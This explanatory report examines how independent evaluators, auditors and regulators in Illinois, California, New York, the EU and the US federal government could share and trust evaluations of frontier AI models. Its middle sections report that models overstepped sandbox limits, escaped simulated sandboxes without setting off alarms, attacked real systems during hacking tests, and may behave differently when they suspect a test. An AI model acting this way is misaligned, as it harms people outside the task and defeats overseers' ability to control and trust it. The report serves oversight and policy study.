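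METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Within three months in 2026, it published assessments of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Overseers who read about different companies may therefore be reading the work of the same small group.

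Because METR studies several companies, it can compare them, and a method it develops at one may help it find a problem at another. It also depends less on any single company's goodwill than an evaluator that studies only one. But a flaw in its method can affect its findings about all of them.

Suppose four developers each have a model with the same danger, and any evaluation has a 10% chance of missing it. The table compares one evaluator who makes the same error everywhere with four evaluators whose errors are independent.

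| | Four independent evaluators | One evaluator with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the danger at one or more developers | 34% | 10% |
| Chance of missing it at all four | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average number of developers at which it goes unnoticed | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average number of misses is the same, and the single evaluator has a better chance of a perfect record, but its failures are much more dangerous because no overseer gets a warning. If four evaluators work separately, at least one will almost certainly find the danger, and overseers can then ask the others to look again.

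The overseers also have ties to METR. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund it, and the European AI Office pays it for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If the two bodies later reach the same view as METR, it may be partly because they learned the method from METR, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

A central evaluator is also an attractive target for attackers. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that holds secrets from several competing developers must be at least as secure as they are, or the developers will have good reason to show it less.

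More evaluators would help, but money alone may not produce independent ones. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which will let it do more work but won't add a second evaluator. Accenture's programme could train many new evaluators, but Anthropic is paying for the work. Pooled funding would weaken the financial tie, but it would reduce dependence on METR only if some of the money went to groups with different staff and methods.

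Overseers could get much of the benefit without duplicating everything. For each major finding, they could ask the developer to let a second evaluator examine the hidden evidence and repeat the analyses the conclusion most depends on. For the acceleration assessment, that might mean the missing work on bottlenecks and the choice of benchmarks. The second evaluator should have had no part in METR's original work and should publish its own conclusion, including any disagreement.

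## Claude Mythos 5.2: what repeating a test cannot check

A second evaluator who repeated METR's analyses might find a wrong calculation or a badly chosen benchmark. Repetition helps much less when a test worked as designed but it is unclear what the result means. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026, is an example.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, ran Claude Mythos 5.2 in it, and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version.

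The test measures the model's tendency to overstep its limits when it is able to. A strong sandbox would have made the test less sensitive, since a model can use outside files only if it can reach them. The 3.1% figure therefore does not predict how often the model would escape a well-built sandbox.

Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. Such a rating depends on much more than one test. For earlier models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its assessment on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling was sufficient. An overseer that relies on the rating also relies on every claim that supports it. An overseer that uses only the 3.1% figure has to work out for itself what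 that figure implies.

### What the fall from 39% to 3.1% shows

An overseer needs to know the number of scenarios to tell how precise the 3.1% is. Ten failures in 320 scenarios and 31 in 1,000 both come to 3.1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5% to 5.7% with 320 scenarios and 2.1% to 4.4% with 1,000. Even with 1,000 scenarios, the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be only two scenarios, which could easily be chance. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance in a test of either size.

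A second overseer who re-ran the test properly would therefore very probably find the same fall, but would not learn why it happened. Anthropic may have trained its models to respect limits, or newer models may be better at recognising tests and behave well mainly when they recognise one. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagreed in October about which explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

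### How often the model suspects a test

In December, the AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. In Anthropic's tests, the model's outputs also showed this suspicion more often than those of other recent Claude models. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

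A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, which allow the model to flag a suspected test but advise it to act as if the consequences may be real. So the 96% figure measures how often awareness could have distorted the results, not how often it did. The figure also comes from a different test, so the share may differ in the sandbox scenarios.

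Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer to the effect that awareness of being tested has on behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means this awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

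The same post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because the direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, in which case 3.1% is too low, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Mythos 5 is a possible example of the second kind. In July 2026 it attacked real people during one of the British institute's hacking tests, the incident that led the institute to pause some of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications,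 that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so suspicion of a test can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a second run meets the same doubt

Suppose a model oversteps its limits in 3% of scenarios when it suspects it is being tested and in 20% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in every scenario of a certain set. Two overseers each run 1,000 scenarios from that set, and each finds about 30 failures. Pooling their results narrows the margin of error from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.7, but the estimate is still 3%, and the rate that matters for real use is 20%. Re-performance would find no mistake in either overseer's work.

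Financial auditors seldom have this problem when they recount the stock in a warehouse, because the stock is the same whether or not anyone is counting it. A closer comparison is the PIP factory, where staff hid the evidence before each announced visit.

Repeating a test that is too easy or too short also gives the same inadequate answer each time. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Setting a limit would have required more hard tasks, so a second team with the same 38 could not have done it either. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion drew on trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic, so anyone who relies on it also relies on those.

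Overseers can also repeat a sound test that doesn't measure what they need to know. Britain's institute asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives figures for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one.

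This does not contradict Anthropic's 3.1%, because the institute measured what the model could do when told to break out, while Anthropic measured how often it overstepped its limits. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's containment would hold needs the first kind of test. The second kind is more relevant to concerns about an agent accessing files it shouldn't during ordinary work, and repeating either test would not answer the other question.

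### What the results still show, and what could add to them

Evaluators still use tests that models recognise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such tests as important evidence of alignment failures, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but it still uses the tests in its assessments.

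This suggests that overseers should treat good and bad results differently. The 39% for Mythos 5 is a strong warning whether or not the model suspected it was being tested, because a model that oversteps its limits whenever it decides a situation isn't real could easily misjudge a real one. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is good news but weaker evidence, because some unknown part of the improvement may disappear outside the test.

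The most direct way to reduce the doubt is to measure how suspicion affects the model's behaviour. An evaluator could present the same tasks in more and less realistic forms, record how often the model suspects a test in each, and compare its behaviour. If the failure rate stayed near 3% as suspicion fell, overseers could worry less that suspicion had affected the result. Researchers with access to the model's internal states could also weaken the signals associated with being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. Usually only the developer has that access, but an overseer can ask for the results.

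Records of ordinary use are useful for a different reason, because a user's real work looks less like a test to the model. In the system card for Mythos 5.1 (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic says its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Rates from such monitoring are not directly comparable with the 3.1%, because the sandbox test was built around opportunities to take a stray password and most ordinary requests offer none. These rates also leave out any behavior that the monitoring failed to detect.

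Developers can search old test records for incidents too. During hacking tests, Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched for other cases. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, whose review found no other cases as severe.

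This search covered real events, including ones nobody had designed as a test of alignment, so its errors should differ from those of the sandbox test. Some errors may still overlap, because Claude was reviewing the behaviour of Claude models. A second evaluator could read a random sample of the 9.2 million transcripts or review them with another developer's model. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so another overseer who used that partner's test environment might have had the same faulty connection.

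An overseer can also make its decision depend less on the model's good behaviour. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A banking regulator could apply the same principle by requiring banks to keep passwords and customer files out of an agent's reach, so that an error in the 3.1% figure would matter much less.

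These precautions will probably become more important. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI systems, including audits before release, was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

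### One model, two products

Even a result that overseers fully trust applies only to what the evaluator tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

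Findings about the underlying model's tendencies, such as the sandbox result, should mostly carry over between Mythos and Fable. An overseer might still want to run a short check on Fable, in case its safeguards interrupt some of the actions the test counts.

Findings about dangerous capabilities carry over from Mythos 5.2 to Fable, but much less so in the other direction. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, which indicates what a user might get from Fable if its safeguards failed. A poor hacking score for Fable would show very little about Mythos, because Fable's safeguards block requests such as writing attack code, and Anthropic then has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead. Part of the score would therefore reflect Opus 4.8's ability.

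Findings about Fable's safeguards do not apply to Mythos, and may not carry over from one version of Fable to the next. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. That could well be true if most of the requests Fable stopped blocking were harmless, but the drop in blocks can't show whether they were. An overseer that had accepted safeguard tests of Fable 5.1 would need new ones for 5.2.

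The overseer also has to find out which product a company uses, and this can be difficult. Companies with an enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, without joining the approval programme for cybersecurity work. A bank might therefore use Fable on its employees' computers and Mythos to check its software.

### When a result goes out of date

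Evaluators often finish testing before the model is final. METR (2026) published its summary of Mythos 5.2 on release day, but its observations are of an early snapshot and date from 23 September, 47 days earlier. For its broader view, METR refers readers to the later report on Anthropic's research, in which the same snapshot appears as "Model 3 Early". An overseer who had both documents but missed the name change could think METR had tested two models.

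A result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the products and tools rather than the model's ability. The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model, so better tools might not have changed the outcome much. Still, once the tools work properly, the old score is a less reliable guide to what the model can help people do.

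Repeating every test after every small change would be far too expensive, so it makes more sense for overseers to agree in advance which changes require which tests.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer has trained the model further | A sample of all the earlier tests, then full tests wherever the results differ |
| The developer has changed the safeguards | The safeguards; earlier findings about the underlying model still apply |
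| The model has new tools or wider access | The tasks that these make possible |
| Someone has found a better way to elicit a capability | Every test of that capability with a reassuring result |
| An incident contradicts the result | The test's validity first, then the behaviour |

The sample tested after further training has to be large enough to detect the change in question. If the sandbox failure rate went back up to 39%, 100 scenarios would almost certainly reveal it. But if the rate rose from 3% to 6%, the expected number of failures would rise only from three to six, and a sample of 100 would miss the change more often than not. The evaluator should also record how often the new version suspects it is being tested. If failures fall while suspicion rises, the overseer still can't tell whether the model has improved.

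### How many trials are enough

Two overseers can agree that a test is valid and up to date and still reasonably disagree about whether it is enough. If a model has no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Failure rate the overseer wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
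|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A small company that gives an agent 200 tasks a month, and has a person check each one, might accept a bound of 1%, because that means about two failures a month at most and the person would probably catch them. At the same bound, a regulator whose banks run a million tasks a month would have to allow for 10,000 failures, so it could sensibly insist on 0.1% or less. It could commission another 2,700 trials to add to the first 300. If one of those 3,000 trials failed, it would need about 4,700 in total to get the bound down to 0.1%.

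Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is a rate per scenario in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses. It would fail both standards if every task at a bank gave the model a similar opportunity. If only one in 100 did, the rate per task would be about 0.03%, which meets even the stricter standard. The regulator would need good evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which it can measure at the banks it supervises without access to Anthropic.

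The 1% bound also assumes that the 300 trials are independent. If they consist of 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%. An evaluation report should therefore state the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

Evaluation awareness could further reduce the number of useful trials. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 300 trials, only 12 would be free of that suspicion. An overseer with good evidence that suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour can count all 300 trials and keep the upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Without that evidence, the overseer can count only the 12, and 12 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 22%.

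## State, federal and European rules: could one evaluation satisfy them all?

AI laws seldom set a maximum failure rate, so a regulator that wants to rule out a rate of 0.1%, for example, usually has to choose that figure itself. The laws also differ on what an outsider should examine. Illinois will require audits of AI companies, the European Union requires tests of AI models, and California and New York mainly require companies to publish what they have done.

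Suppose the evaluator in the hacking example has spent its month on the sixty practice networks and concluded that the model cannot break into corporate networks without human help. The developer had revenue of more than $500 million last year and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train the model, so the most demanding duties in all three state laws apply to it. It also sells the model in Europe and wants every authority to accept this one evaluation.

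### Illinois: an audit of the company

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year from January 2028 to audit its compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which generally rely on developers' own disclosures. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

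The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the section of the Act on catastrophic risk. This section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses such risks, uses outside testers and decides whether to release a model. If the framework promises an outside hacking test before each release, the auditor would look for evidence that the test took place and that the people who approved the release considered the result. The test report would be useful evidence for the audit but could not replace it.

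The auditor may also have to consider whether the report is right, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer announces that its model can't hack corporate networks, the auditor can hardly judge that statement without reading the evaluation. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reasonably trusted a faulty evaluation would therefore comply with the Act, and its auditor could correctly confirm this even though the model was dangerous.

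The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the Act does not clearly bar an employee who owns shares in the developer from working on the audit. It also does not expressly stop the hacking evaluator from becoming the auditor and reviewing its own work.

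Audits must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase the Act does not define. If it means the accountants' rules, the auditor would have to assess the evaluator's competence, objectivity and methods before using the hacking report. An auditor who read the phrase more loosely might check only that the report exists.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices and may forbid notes or copies. These limits protect secrets but make it hard to re-mark a large sample of transcripts. It is also unclear whether the auditor's right covers transcripts that only the evaluator holds, so the developer would need to secure access to them when it commissions the evaluation.

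A yearly audit will often cover several releases. If a developer released six models in a year and skipped the hacking test for one of them, an auditor who picked two of the six at random to examine closely would have a one-in-three chance of picking that one.

### What Illinois officials can see

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow.

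DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles a state body to the unredacted report. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact it. The Act exempts full audit reports held by the agency or attorney general from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain one. A developer could volunteer it, or the attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years, so it should still exist if an accident leads to an investigation.

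METR was allowed to tell readers whether its findings depended on material Anthropic had removed. Illinois gives its auditors no such right, and the developer makes its redactions after the auditor has signed the report. An official who reads that a company "substantially complied" and then finds several pages blacked out can't tell whether the conclusion depends on those pages. An auditor could reduce the problem by listing the evidence for each conclusion in terms general enough that the developer would have no good reason to redact them.

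### California and New York: publishing what outsiders did

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by disclosing that, unless its framework had promised to use them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

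A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. This makes the promises in the framework binding, but it could also lead a cautious company to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor then agreed on a version that replaced much of the text with language similar to California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains this version, does not require an outside audit but lets a state office consider further reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for details such as the number of trials and the model version tested.

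In both states, the hacking evaluation might fill only a few lines of the developer's published report. These laws give neither state a right to the full evaluation or its transcripts.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the state has limited means of verifying those claims. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but SB 53 gives the office no power to test a model. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

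### Europe: a duty to test the model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. (The study did not cover the United States or China.)

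The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers to use outside evaluators in many cases, though the Act itself does not. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Independent evaluators must test the model for each risk alongside the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

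The other exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, which the code calls a safe reference model. The developer must know the earlier model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise any materially different risk. If our developer released a smaller model that met these conditions for hacking, the developer would not need another outside hacking evaluation.

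This saves work, but a mistake about the first model could carry over to the second. The code limits how far such a mistake can spread by normally requiring the reference model to have gone through a full risk assessment. Without that rule, a developer could compare each model only with the one before. If the developer allowed a rise of one percentage point each time, the tenth successor could score ten points higher than the only fully tested model.

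Signatories send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. That report should include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. In the hacking example, the developer could make sure that its contract with the evaluator allows the evaluator's report to be shared with the AI Office.

The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model. It may do so when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It therefore does not have to rely on the hacking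 report, although repeating the work would take staff and time.

### The federal framework and its secret threshold

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. Developers can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The framework's benchmarks and threshold are classified. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release information about the framework.

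Secrecy has benefits here, as it does for the British institute's private tasks. Developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, and secret tasks are less likely to share faults with the private evaluator's sixty networks.

But other overseers would find it very hard to rely on the result. Suppose Illinois officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hacking ability, and federal officials tell them only that it fell below the threshold. If the federal test misses 10% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones, the chance that this model is dangerous falls to about 3%. If the test instead misses 60% of dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 14%. Illinois officials can't tell which figure to use unless they know how often the test misses dangerous models.

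Illinois would also need to know the threshold to decide whether "below" was reassuring. A model that broke into 15 of 60 networks would be below a threshold of 20 but above a threshold of 10.

The government could reveal more without publishing its tasks, including the model version, the test dates, the number of tasks, the amount of effort put into elicitation, and an estimate of how often the test misses a known danger. Officials with security clearances could also read the details and advise their own agencies. The Illinois agency that receives the audit reports includes the state's homeland security office, which may well employ such officials.

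Federal secrecy could also restrict what the states receive from developers. All three state laws allow redactions for national security and to comply with federal law. SB 53 goes further and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement barred a developer from disclosing the test results, California might not be able to require a summary of them.

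### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed deadlines with the White House's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

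The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also omits what they will examine, how much access they will get and who will read their reports. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding".

The pledges could still matter, because a company that hires an auditor now could choose one that meets the Illinois rules on competence and independence and gain a year's practice before those rules apply. But a company could also keep its pledge by commissioning a narrow review that nobody else sees.

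A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would regulate auditors more closely by having the government license and oversee the independent verification organisations that large developers would hire to audit them. It was a bipartisan discussion draft when DLA Piper described it in July 2026, so its audit provisions are not binding. Legislators would have to reintroduce any bill left unfinished when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

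Licensing could help overseers who rely on an auditor they did not choose. Its value would depend on whether the government checked the auditors' work, as the MDSAP regulators do, or only their applications.

### The rules compared

The table leaves out the Great American AI Act because it is only a draft.

| Rules | What is examined | Who examines it | Access | Who sees the full report | How often | What counts as passing |
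|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The company's compliance | Independent auditor, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Auditor and developer; no explicit right for the state | Yearly | Substantial compliance with the Act |
| California and New York | Risks from the model, as the developer's framework provides | Developer; outsiders are optional | No right for outsiders | Developer and anyone it chooses | With each new or substantially modified model | No set standard; the developer defines its own risk thresholds |
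| EU Act and code | The model and its systemic risks | Developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Enough for a proper evaluation; the Commission can request source code | AI Office, if confidentiality agreements allow | Before release, with updates as risks change | Risks the developer judges acceptable, subject to the Commission's powers |
| US federal framework | The model | US government | Up to 30 days before release, voluntarily | US government | As new frontier models appear | Classified |
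| December pledges | Not stated in the deadlines | External auditor | Not stated | Not stated | No date for finishing | Not stated |

The last column matters most if the evaluation goes badly. Suppose the model breaks into 20 of the 60 networks. California, New York and Illinois would require the developer to follow its own framework and not to mislead anyone about the risk. If the framework allowed release with extra safeguards, the developer could release the model. In Europe, the developer would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the Commission could intervene if it disagreed. None of these laws specifies how many successful break-ins are too many.

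There is good reason not to set a fixed pass mark. Tests change quickly, and a pass mark of 10 networks out of 60 would mean little once evaluators had replaced the networks with harder ones. A fixed mark could also encourage developers to aim just below it. But without one, two overseers can require the same test and draw opposite conclusions from the same result, so neither can rely on the other's "pass".

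In many other countries, evaluation bodies cannot act on what they find. Almost every body in the twenty-jurisdiction study lacked that power, and only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. If such a body found that a model had broken into 20 networks, it could only tell someone else.

### What could be shared and what each overseer must add

All these authorities could use the same factual record of the hacking evaluation, because its contents don't depend on which law applies. The record would be as detailed as a good SOC 2 report, with the transcripts and scoring rules attached. If the evaluator stored it in a standard form, each overseer could check a sample without asking for the test to be rerun.

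The conclusions are harder to share because the laws define the danger differently, although the three American states use almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk. Broadly, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also be acting without meaningful human oversight. The hacking evaluation fits this condition well because it tested the model without human help.

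The EU's code also covers models that enable people to carry out large attacks. A model that fails to break into any network on its own might still make a mediocre hacker dangerous. The evaluator would need extra tests in which people of different skill levels attack the networks with and without the model. The American states' definitions give developers less reason to pay for such tests.

A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited in the twenty-jurisdiction study, found a similar difference in incident reporting. The American terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the EU Act. An evaluator should therefore describe plainly what the model did before placing the result in any legal category.

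| Overseer | What it could take from the hacking evaluation | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Evidence that the test took place, and its results | Company records of the release decision, internal controls and compliance with the framework |
| California and New York | A summary of the result and the evaluator's role | The developer's other risk assessments and its incident reports |
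| EU AI Office | Evidence on hacking without human help | Tests of help for human attackers, evidence on the other three risks, and the developer's case that the risks are acceptable |
| US government | Methods and results to compare with its own | Its classified tests |

A shared evaluation would satisfy the largest share of requirements in the American states, because two of them require little more than a summary. The federal government would rely on it least, since it will presumably want to run its own tests whatever the private evaluator found.

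The developer would also have to plan ahead, because by the time Illinois asks for an audit, the evaluator may have deleted its transcripts or lost access to the model. The contract for the original evaluation could require the evaluator to keep its records, answer questions from named authorities, and tell all of them if it later finds a mistake.

### The case for mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, authorities agree to accept evaluations carried out under one another's rules. None of the laws described here provides for this. The three state laws let developers comply through federal rules in some cases, but not through another state's law or the EU's.

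California and New York let a designated federal rule satisfy only their incident reporting requirements. Illinois lets one satisfy its whole Act, but only if the rule also requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The voluntary federal review requires no such audits, so it seems unlikely to qualify. Latham & Watkins notes that a future federal framework might qualify.

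The main argument for recognition is that good evaluators are scarce. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to meet the Illinois requirements at first, because traditional auditors may lack AI safety expertise and AI researchers may lack auditing experience. Suppose developers release 24 major models a year, and five authorities each want a month-long hacking test of every one. That would take 120 months of work, or ten teams for a year. If the authorities shared one month-long test of each model and each added a week of its own work per model, they would need about 54 months, or four and a half teams.

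The authorities could spend some of the time saved on making the shared test more thorough. Recognition would also help authorities that can't get access to the models on their own. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, and most of them can't easily compel a frontier developer to cooperate.

### Would the weakest regime set the standard?

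The usual objection is that developers would take their models to whichever authority was easiest to satisfy. Suppose evaluations in four jurisdictions each miss 10% of dangerous models, while those in a fifth miss 40%. If all five must accept one another's results, a developer can have its model evaluated in the fifth, and the 40% miss rate then applies everywhere. A developer might do this without intending to hide anything, because the weakest evaluation will often also be the cheapest and quickest.

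The twenty-jurisdiction study describes Christoph's argument that companies can easily vary their AI compliance by market. Because the expensive part is building the model, a company can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation in Europe and much less elsewhere. If recognition let a developer use its least detailed documentation in every market, standards would fall.

Iradukunda takes the opposite view, arguing that signatories are likely to follow the EU's code worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different version for each market is expensive. The strictest regime would then set the standard.

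A hacking test examines the same underlying model in every jurisdiction, so a thorough test done for Europe is just as informative in Illinois. But the developer can write a fuller summary for one authority than for another. Authorities would therefore lose less by recognising detailed test records than by recognising one another's certificates or summaries.

They could also refuse to recognise anything weaker than their own rules, as Illinois does when it asks for federal audit requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. This prevents a race to the bottom in written requirements, but two laws with identical wording can produce very different audits if only one has an authority that checks the auditors. Illinois would have stronger protection if it also compared a sample of the audits.

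An overseer that recognizes another's rule also needs a way to withdraw that recognition. California and New York must revoke their recognition of a federal rule if it stops meeting their conditions, and Illinois must update its guidance. These requirements would help if the federal government openly weakened the rule, but much less if it left the text unchanged and enforced it less.

An authority that recognises another's rules can also lose the information it would need to notice such a change. For example, Illinois may recognise a federal rule that does not require companies to report incidents to Illinois. New York avoids this problem because the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer that follows a recognised federal rule to send the state copies of its incident reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. Authorities could apply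 the same rule to evaluations, so that every authority that accepts a result also receives the test record and any later corrections.
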